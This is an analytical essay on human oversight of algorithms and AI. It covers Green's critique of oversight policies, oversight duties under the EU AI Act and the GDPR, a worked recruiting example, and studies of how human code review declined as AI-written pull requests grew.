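People's later outcomes don't always show whether a score was right, because the decision can affect the outcome. If the Polish software wrongly put a woman in the third profile, and she stayed unemployed because she received no training, her record would seem to confirm the score.

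VioGén has the same problem in reverse. If a Spanish officer raises a victim's risk score and the police protect her, the absence of a further attack could mean that the protection worked or that the officer was wrong to raise the score. If the officer keeps a low score and the victim is attacked, the mistake is clear. A police force that learned only from later attacks would therefore find scores that were too low much more easily than scores that were too high.

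As with Cigna's denials, a better test would be for independent experts to read a random sample of files, here without seeing the score. Experts can also be wrong, especially about the future, but the score would not have influenced them.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments often treat an algorithm as safe to use because an official can overrule it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that call for human oversight, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers on American risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that the official must be able to disagree with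 the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid depending on it.

Green argues that the evidence does not support any of these approaches. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. American judges, for example, frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Like Romeo and Conti, Green reports that explanations can increase misplaced trust. He also reports that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

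Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable and let agencies shift the blame for its errors from the leaders who bought it to the staff who use it. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators made a mistake, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had put such a system into use.

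Green also opposes using the override rate as a test of oversight. European and British data-protection regulators warn in their guidance that if officials agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. Green thinks an algorithm that needs frequent correction should be improved or withdrawn. The test would also count against careful officials whose algorithm was rarely wrong.

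Green proposes replacing these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency would publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until it had passed a public, democratic review. Green would still keep officials involved in decisions. He sees promise, for instance, in asking them to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

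The Allegheny study is the most direct evidence against the broad claim that people cannot correct algorithms. Green acknowledges that staff there overrode many errors, but cites other research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. These findings are compatible, since the Allegheny workers corrected some wrong scores and followed others. Green's emphasis on human limits may also understate the room for improvement in the Polish case. An agency cannot completely eliminate automation bias through training, but it can give staff more time for each interview and make it easier to record a disagreement.

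Other scholars defend human oversight partly for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, argue that it keeps a person answerable for the decision and allows empathy with someone's circumstances. They accept that overseers may rely too much on the system or lack time and knowledge, but still consider the extra safeguard preferable from a regulator's point of view. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, also calls human oversight a fundamental safeguard, but criticises European law for doing too little to integrate overseers into governance.

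The disagreement depends partly on what human review is compared with. An official who catches a few of an algorithm's errors improves on the algorithm running alone, provided she doesn't introduce as many of her own. Green instead compares using the algorithm under review with not using it at all. If an agency adopts a poor tool only because an official can overrule it, her few corrections may not make up for the errors that remain.

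Poland's experience supports Green in that auditors and judges achieved what the override had not. It also shows that democratic approval is worth little when important details are left out. Parliament passed the reform without the scoring rules, which the ministry then kept secret. In Allegheny, scores went wrong because of a fault in live database queries, which a review of the tool's design before adoption could easily have missed. Until someone found the fault, families depended on call workers who could still look up the records themselves.

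## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that develop some AI systems, called providers, to make it possible for people to oversee those systems effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems, called deployers, to assign that oversight to suitable people. An employer that buys software for ranking job applicants is a deployer. Article 14 relies on the word "effectively" without defining it precisely, much as the policies that Green examined relied on "meaningful".

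### Which systems the duty covers

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of these. The first is AI that serves as a safety component in products that EU law already regulates and Annex I of the Act lists, such as medical devices. The second is AI for the sensitive uses in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing, migration and the courts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by the lawyers Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of the AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

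Most AI-written code and text therefore falls outside Article 14. A company can merge AI-written code that nobody has read without breaching that article, but a provider that puts such code into a high-risk system must still meet the Act's requirements for that system. Published text comes under Article 50, on transparency. According to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it editorially and someone is responsible for publishing it. This exemption gives publishers a reason to claim a review even if it was superficial. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) notes that, in the Commission's guidelines, how Article 50 applies repeatedly depends on whether someone exercised real control.

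The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Cigna's matching rule and Poland's points system would probably fall outside the Act because people had written out their rules in full.

A company can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* summarises the Commission's reasoning that human involvement does not change what the system is for, and that the law requires oversight because a system is already classified as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the exemption is available only if the system does no profiling.

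Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in this exemption. It can apply, for instance, to a system that is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and no authority checks the decision before the system goes on sale. Yet people may over-rely on a system that is only supposed to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest providers should have to consider automation bias before they claim the exemption.

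### When the duties begin

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It also stresses that the new dates are fixed, so the rules will start even if the standards are unfinished.

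The dates had not changed again by late November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) both give 2 December 2027 as the start of a related duty.

Many high-risk systems will stay outside the rules for longer, because a system already on the market when the rules start comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a ranking tool bought in 2027 without coming under Article 26, if its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, but under the Commission's draft guidelines they have until 2 August 2030.

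### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the article as it has stood since the Omnibus. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must meet this design duty before anyone knows how many cases a particular customer will run through the system.

The aim of human oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Part of the human reviewer's job is therefore to deal with errors that the provider could not remove.

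Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The number of cases per reviewer is arguably part of the context of use, but the paragraph does not mention it.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

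- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

These requirements all describe abilities, so a provider can show that a system has an override function without showing that anyone uses it well. Polish counsellors had such a function but seldom used it, for reasons a software company could not have fixed.

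Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes using facial recognition to identify people from a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This two-person minimum is the only amount of checking that Article 14 prescribes.

The benefit of a second check depends on how independent it is of the first. If each person caught 60% of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 16% would get past both, compared with 40% for one person. But two people who compare the same blurred photograph with the same police portrait will probably make some of the same mistakes. The second check also halves review capacity, which gives a busy office a reason to shorten both checks.

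EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exception covers fields where a second opinion may matter most, because a mistaken match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### The deployer's duty

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other paragraphs require deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months. Deployers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at work, and tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious enough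 risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

None of this explicitly requires a deployer to oversee the system. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, examines the problem in *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle). Read literally, Article 26(2) specifies who should carry out oversight but not whether anyone has to. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. On that reading, the duty would largely end once the provider had sold a system that people could oversee if they wanted to.

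Wojdyło rejects this reading. He argues that deployers must carry out the oversight measures because they must follow the provider's instructions, which have to describe those measures. He also relies on the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. Recital 66 describes human oversight requirements as necessary to mitigate risk, which would make little sense if deployers could opt out. His argument is convincing, but as he notes, the duty to follow the instructions adds nothing if the provider neglects to include oversight measures in them.

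### Time, caseload and detection

Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum time per case, maximum caseload or required detection rate for reviewers, and they do not require anyone to measure detection. The recitals on oversight do not add these requirements. Recital 73 covers functions that help a person decide whether, when and how to intervene, and recital 91 explains competence mainly as an adequate level of AI literacy. Corrêa and colleagues also criticise the Act for lacking provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

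The Act's closest wording to a requirement that reviewers have enough time is "necessary support" in Article 26(2). A court could hold that a reviewer with too little time lacks necessary support, but it could also hold that a help desk and a manual are enough.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with which systems are high-risk, so they do not settle the matter, and they are not binding. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that they were due on 2 February. According to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to issue separate guidelines in 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. In May the Commission still described these as future work.

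European standards bodies are also drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The German body, DIN, published its version in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The public abstract describes terminology, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, and does not mention caseload or detection. The standard is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a fixed number of minutes per case, because a border guard and a radiologist need different amounts of time. It could still require providers to test how detection changes as the caseload rises.

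Article 27 requires certain deployers to complete an impact assessment before they use a high-risk system, including a description of how they will carry out human oversight. The Commission is taking comments on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027. A question in the template about the expected number of cases per reviewer would make deployers estimate the workload before they started, although their answers would not show how reviewers worked afterwards.

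In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody explains how companies should carry out the oversight duty or how anyone would enforce it. This complaint fairly describes the legal text but overlooks the draft standard.

### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Article 14 names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias. They could not find out from the drafting history why legislators chose this bias and no other. For example, the Act does not mention the opposite tendency, in which people sometimes distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a human.

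Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that the explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the provider, although the bias occurs at the deployer's premises. Its causes include tiredness, workload, complex tasks, poor training and a lack of accountability for the outcome. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the other factors. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Articles 14 and 26(2) together as requiring deployers to promote awareness too, as far as they control the causes. They call this reading plausible, but the Act does not state it explicitly.

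Providers might treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. Laux and Ruschemeier think this is too little, because oversight must be effective and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour doesn't make it effective. They also warn that a provider that fears a fine might overcorrect and design its system to express doubt about everything, which would encourage reviewers to reject good recommendations. Those rejections would harm the deployer and the people affected.

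Awareness is hard to prove because it is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest using the occurrence of automation bias as evidence that a provider or deployer failed to create awareness. But one wrong decision rarely shows bias, since attentive reviewers also make mistakes. Researchers usually establish bias by experiment, but re-creating a workplace for an experiment would be slow and expensive for a court, and no standard test exists. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, the information given to reviewers and the time stamps on their decisions.

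It can also be unclear what the unbiased decision would have been. Researchers give the example of a hiring software provider that treats selection as fair if each group's success rate is at least 80% of the best group's rate. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but the employer may still consider it fair. EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context and judges' intuition. The numbers are too small to show much, because inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

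Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with that research, so the legal requirement would become stricter as knowledge improved. The most rigorous version would require testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would accept the cost and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists as an alternative.

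A checklist would probably improve workplaces like the Polish job centres, where any outsider could see the short interviews and the fear of supervisors. It would reveal less about a calm, well-staffed office where reviewers had stopped disagreeing with the machine. Testing may also cost less than Laux and Ruschemeier fear. A deployer can seed known errors among its real cases, as airports do, and measure how many the reviewers catch without re-creating anything. Seeding works only for errors with a clear answer, such as a qualification that the software overlooked, and it cannot settle whether a selection was fair.

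### Whether unworkable oversight already breaks the law

On a stricter reading, an arrangement already fails to comply with the Act if reviewers can't realistically check the number of cases they receive, because they can't oversee the system effectively. The Act therefore doesn't need to set a caseload figure. Wojdyło comes close to this position in *Human oversight of AI systems*, arguing that oversight must be real and that companies should adapt their systems to the law rather than have the law relaxed to suit systems built for speed. Some systems may then have to run more slowly. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about control rooms on practical grounds.

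Wojdyło's example is an AI system that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes anyone it catches cheating. A removed student permanently loses the chance to sit the exam. Wojdyło concludes that a person must have enough time to examine each case before the system removes the student. If the system flagged 200 students in an hour and each case took three minutes, the university would need ten reviewers. With fewer, it would have to let some students continue and examine their cases later.

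But Wojdyło does not require a person to check every output of every high-risk system. Where a decision can be reversed, he would accept later review of selected cases, such as those someone challenges. He adds that good practice would include periodic tests of other results. Those tests matter because reviewers can learn almost nothing about the other decisions from the ones people challenge, as with Cigna's denials.

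The wording strongly supports the strict reading. It would be odd to call a system "effectively" overseen when its reviewers have one second per case, and proportionality does little to excuse a deployer that makes serious decisions in bulk. However, paragraph 4 concerns what the system enables people to do, so a provider can comply by supplying a well-designed product, even if a customer then overloads it. The text also gives no way to tell where overload begins, so a court could confidently find a violation only in extreme cases, as under California's law.

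Providers could state in a system's instructions how many cases one person can check in an hour, and Article 26(1) would then oblige deployers to stay within that number. Few providers will volunteer this figure, because a low limit makes a product more expensive to use. A technical standard that required the figure and supporting test results would remove the disadvantage for honest providers.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

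Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent. This right applies whether or not the software counts as AI, and it does not depend on when the AI Act starts to apply.

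The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) made it harder to satisfy this rule with an official who approves everything, the loophole that Green criticised. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts, and banks use them to decide on loans. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court looked at the whole process and asked whether the score was decisive for the final decision. If the bank draws strongly on the score, producing the score can itself count as an automated decision, even though a bank employee can decide otherwise.

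Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. Even if a deployer trains its staff, provides an override button and warns about automation bias, its decisions may still count as automated under the GDPR if a score determines them in practice. The GDPR test addresses rubber-stamping more directly because it concerns how much the score actually influenced the decision.

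Laux and Ruschemeier note that the required level of human involvement remains unclear, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a person made the decision. If a bank's staff refuse 99% of applicants with low scores, they may be following the score blindly, or they may be reaching the same view from the applicants' bank statements. It may be impossible to tell which from a single loan, but the bank could ask staff to decide a random sample of applications without seeing the score. If they approved 30% of low-scoring applicants in that sample and 1% when they saw the score, the score would clearly be influencing their decisions. This test would show how much influence the score has, but not whether decisions are better with or without it.

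### A recruiter with 500 applications a day

Suppose an employer receives 500 job applications a day. An AI system ranks them, and one recruiter decides whom to interview. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists CV screening and candidate ranking among the typical high-risk uses, and notes that having a human formally make the final decision does not necessarily change this. Assume the system comes under the Act once the rules apply, and that the recruiter has six hours a day for reading. She would have 43 seconds per application. At five minutes each, she could read 72 a day, so reading all 500 would take seven recruiters.

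In practice, the recruiter might read the 50 top-ranked applications for about seven minutes each and reject the other 450 unread. If the aim is to protect applicants, she would be checking the wrong applications, because anyone the software wrongly ranked low would get no review. If the software had misjudged 2% of the lower 450, nine good candidates a day would be rejected, and she could not catch any of these mistakes however carefully she read the top 50. Her employer sorted the applications by how promising they looked rather than by the risk of a mistake, as triage would have done.

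The provider and the employer hold most of the legal duties and could meet many of them on paper. The recruiter's part might be to attend a course and sign the decisions. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26(2).

| Duty | What might satisfy it on paper | What would show real oversight |
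|---|---|---|
| Competence and training (employer) | A course certificate | Her detection rate on seeded applications with a wrong ranking |
| Authority (employer) | A job description that lets her depart from the ranking | Departures she has made, and performance targets that do not penalise them |
| Support (employer) | A manager she can call | A caseload that leaves time to read the files she decides on |
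| Awareness of automation bias (provider) | A warning on the screen | Her verdicts on a sample of files before and after she sees the ranking |
| Ability to override (provider) | An override button | Changes that independent readers of the same files agree with |
| Keeping logs (employer) | Six months of stored data | An analysis of which files she opened and for how long |

The logs covered by Article 26(6) may provide only limited evidence of oversight, because they contain what the AI system generates automatically, which could be a list of rankings with no record of what the recruiter read. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a companion draft to the one on human oversight, deals with logging. An employer that wants evidence of oversight should make sure before buying that the system records when a person opens a file, when she decides and whether she changes the outcome.

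The employer could quickly expose the problem with the lower pile by planting strong but fictitious candidates among the bottom 450. The recruiter would detect none of them, because she never opens those files. In the same six hours, she could read the top 50 at five minutes each, which takes just over four hours, and then read 22 files picked at random from the rest. After 20 working days she would have read 440 of these random files. If 2% of the lower pile were good candidates and she recognised them all, she would find about nine and could estimate the error rate at 2%, give or take about 1.3 percentage points.

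The software would rank about 180 good candidates too low in that time, and the sample would rescue only those nine. Its main value is that the employer would learn how often the ranking fails and could correct the software, stop using it or hire more readers. An employer can reverse a rejection only while the job is open, so on Wojdyło's reasoning the checks have to come before the employer fills it.

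The recruiter would miss some faults even if she read every file. Suppose that on one day the employer invites 22 of 250 women and 28 of 250 men. The women's rate is 79% of the men's, just below the 80% threshold in the earlier example, but a gap of this size could easily be chance. If the same rates held over 20 days, the employer would have invited 440 of 5,000 women and 560 of 5,000 men, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The gap would not prove discrimination, since the two groups might differ in their qualifications, but the employer would have good reason to investigate. Somebody has to add up the totals to see the gap, and that person needs the authority to suspend the software.

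## Code review at a company that doubled its output

Article 14 does not cover most AI-written code, but many software companies have long required one programmer to check another's work. Platforms such as GitHub organise this check around the pull request, a proposed change to a code base. Colleagues read the altered lines and may comment on them, and one colleague approves the change before it joins the shared code. The platform records who approved each change, when, and what they wrote, so researchers can measure review coverage for a whole company and use written comments as a rough measure of depth.

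Reviewers look for bugs, enforce a common style, learn about code they did not write and pass knowledge to colleagues. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research suggesting that reviewers are better at correcting style and asking about intent than at catching deep errors in logic. If so, a company that cuts back human review may lose its understanding of the code before it notices many more bugs.

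### A target of twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies code review at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed several hundred engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and set no limit on their use. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis.

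Developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the tools' effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after she started using AI, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Suppose a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 when she adopted AI, while her colleagues went from 20 to 22. Her output grew 30% and theirs grew 10%, so the estimated effect would be 1.30 ÷ 1.10, an increase of 18%. The method assumes that her output would have changed as theirs did if she had not adopted AI. Developers' output was flat before they adopted AI, which supports the assumption, but other changes in a developer's working habits in the same month would still distort the result.

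The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output barely changed when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use. The researchers' main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, and that a company-wide trend accounted for the rest of the doubling. Other methods gave smaller estimates of the effect of adoption, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. This uncertainty matters less for review than for deciding whether to buy the tools, because the extra pull requests needed checking whatever had caused them.

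The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests therefore grew less than the amount of code that somebody would have had to read. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

### How the company kept up

Across the company, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI program rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without writing anything stayed near half.

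The total was growing, so these shares don't show how the counts changed. The table starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and assumes the starting shares apply to the same months.

| What the pull request received | Early 2025, out of 100 | April 2026, out of 310 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9.0 times |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
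| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| AI review (overlaps with the other rows) | 19 | 260 | 13.7 times |

On this calculation, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and the number with a human comment also rose. The second increase depends more on the starting point. The share of merged pull requests with a human comment had peaked at about 48% before the target, and measured from that peak, the number with a human comment would have risen by a factor of only about 1.4.

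The number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer did 1.1 times as many commented reviews as before and gave 1.9 times as many silent approvals. This fits the records of individual reviewers, in which the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for the kind of review that leads to a comment.

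Among the pull requests that people reviewed, the share with a comment fell from 44% to 31%, although the typical change had nearly doubled in length. Less careful reading is likely part of the explanation, but the records are not enough to prove it. Someone who carefully reads a sound change may have nothing to write, and the AI reviewer may have already raised some points.

Reviewers were no easier on AI-written code than on other code. The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and these grew from almost none to about 90% of the total. He and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Labelled ones were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. The shortage of reviewers' time apparently affected all code.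 Part of the fall in coverage was deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

Waiting times suggest that careful review never caught up. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them skipped the slow queue. The company used nearly every response open to the invented office described at the start. It added reviewers, let a queue grow, left some items unread and probably shortened the checks on others.

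### Whether more bugs got through

If weaker review had let many more faults through, developers would probably have had to undo or repair a larger share of changes. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He et al. estimate that reverts per developer had grown 1.4-fold by April 2026, while all pull requests per developer had grown 1.8-fold.

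They also checked how often an author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging a change. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes than after others, but authors also opened new features 4.8 points more often. Authors who used AI seem to have been busier in general, rather than fixing bugs in particular.

AI-written changes do not seem to be worse in open-source projects either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from AI agents with 2,275 from people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant. All the changes had already passed whatever checks the projects applied, so the comparison doesn't show how they would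 have fared without review.

Together, these results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about slower damage. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it, so an undiscovered security hole produces no revert. The researchers had no data on outages or on how easy the code was to maintain, and they warn that the company may have attached its AI label more often to safer changes.

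The test of follow-up fixes could also miss a decline in review quality. It compares AI-labelled changes with other changes, and people reviewed both at about the same rate. If weaker review let more bugs through in both groups, the comparison would show no difference.

Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole, which could be a sign of lower quality. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones. AI tools also write clearer pull request titles than people do, which makes fixes easier to identify and may exaggerate their growth.

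Steady revert rates could mean that the AI reviewers worked well or that the code had improved. They could also mean that human reviewers had never caught many bugs, as the research cited by Monperrus suggests. A company deciding whether to restore human review would need to know which of these explanations is true, and it cannot tell from the revert rate.

### Why one company is not an average

He and colleagues regard the company's gain in output as an upper bound because the company had unlimited AI tools, strong encouragement from management and many new repositories. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A bank that mostly maintains old software might therefore see a smaller gain and put less pressure on its reviewers.

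Human review could fall further at other companies. A company with a smaller surge in output but no money for extra reviewers could leave more changes unreviewed. One that required human approval for every change would keep its coverage at 100%, but would have a longer queue or quicker approvals. This company's target may also have affected review, because it counted merged pull requests, and a reviewer who held up a change to study it made the monthly figure worse.

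### What open-source projects show

Open-source projects publish their code and usually their review discussions, so researchers can study code review beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which proposes testing whether researchers understand AI-written work, examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. It compared early 2024, when it could detect no AI use, with the nine months to June 2026.

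By the end, people wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as reviewers had written in early 2024, and 46% as many on other pull requests. These figures exclude 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter.

Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, to 2.8 times its earlier level. Multiplying 2.8 by 0.36 or 0.46 gives about 1.0 or 1.3, so the number of comments per contributor may have changed little. This estimate is rough because the two figures do not cover exactly the same pull requests, but it resembles the company's result, where the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. Comments per line may also overstate the loss of attention if AI tools write longer code for the same task.

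Throughout the study, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no detected AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights each contributor equally instead of each pull request.

An invented example shows how that can happen. One developer merges 90 AI-written pull requests and 10 others, and colleagues review 70% of each kind. Ten other developers together merge 10 AI-written pull requests and 90 others, and colleagues review 90% of each kind. Overall, reviewers cover 72% of the AI-written pull requests and 88% of the rest, a gap of 16 points, even though they review AI-written work at the same rate as other work by the same people.

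In the example, review coverage depends on how much a person submits, and the people who submit most also use the most AI. The high-volume accounts fit this pattern. People reviewed about half of their pull requests in early 2024 and under 30% later, or about 40% counting only repositories that stayed active. The company data also fit, with similar coverage for labelled and unlabelled changes by the same author. The gap across all pull requests still matters to users, who run the unread code regardless of how many people wrote it.

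*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,860 public repositories that contained pull requests from both AI agents and people, and found a trend that seems to contradict the company's experience. In mid-2025, projects merged over half of the agent-written pull requests without human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones.

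Before the surge, people at the company reviewed 89% of pull requests, but a shortage of time then reduced coverage of all code. The open-source projects at first accepted agents' work largely unread, and later began to treat it much like other contributions. In both places, AI-written code ended up with about the same review coverage as comparable human-written code.

Open-source maintainers also had more freedom to let changes wait, since no manager had told them to double their output. The median time to merge an agent-written pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for human-written ones rose from about five hours to eight.

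The studies also define review differently. Bodkin and colleagues count only a formal review by someone other than the author. Agarwal and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed even if the only person in the discussion is the one who set the agent to work. Averaged across projects, that person was the only one involved in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while the author was the only person involved in 21.5% of human-written ones.

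If the agent's operator counts as the author, 25% of agent-written pull requests had an independent human review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent counts as the author, its operator becomes an independent reviewer, and the 25% rises to 66%. Neither definition is clearly wrong. An operator who reads the code closely can catch the agent's mistakes, and she knows better than anyone what the code was supposed to do. But she probably wants the change merged, while a colleague might question the idea behind it.

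A project can also review a larger share of its agents' code, or require human review of all of it, while its reviewers grow less careful. Half of the agent-written pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38% of the human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent-written code and commented less over time.

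### Whether AI should replace human reviewers

Monperrus accepts that human reviewers cannot keep up and concludes that companies should stop requiring human review for most changes. He expects that a person who must approve an agent's code will do so because it looks right and the tests pass, so the review delays the work without making it safer. He proposes that a second, independent agent review each change, and that people step in if an agent is uncertain or the change is risky enough. People would still decide on new architecture, high-risk changes and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

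Monperrus argues that an agent can do things a human reviewer has no time for, such as reading the full history of the affected code, running the tests and repairing a fault on the spot. His economic argument is that human review adds less as AI reviewers improve. Let a be the share of bugs that the AI reviewer catches, and h the share of the remaining bugs that a person then catches:

extra share of bugs caught by the person = (1 − a) × h

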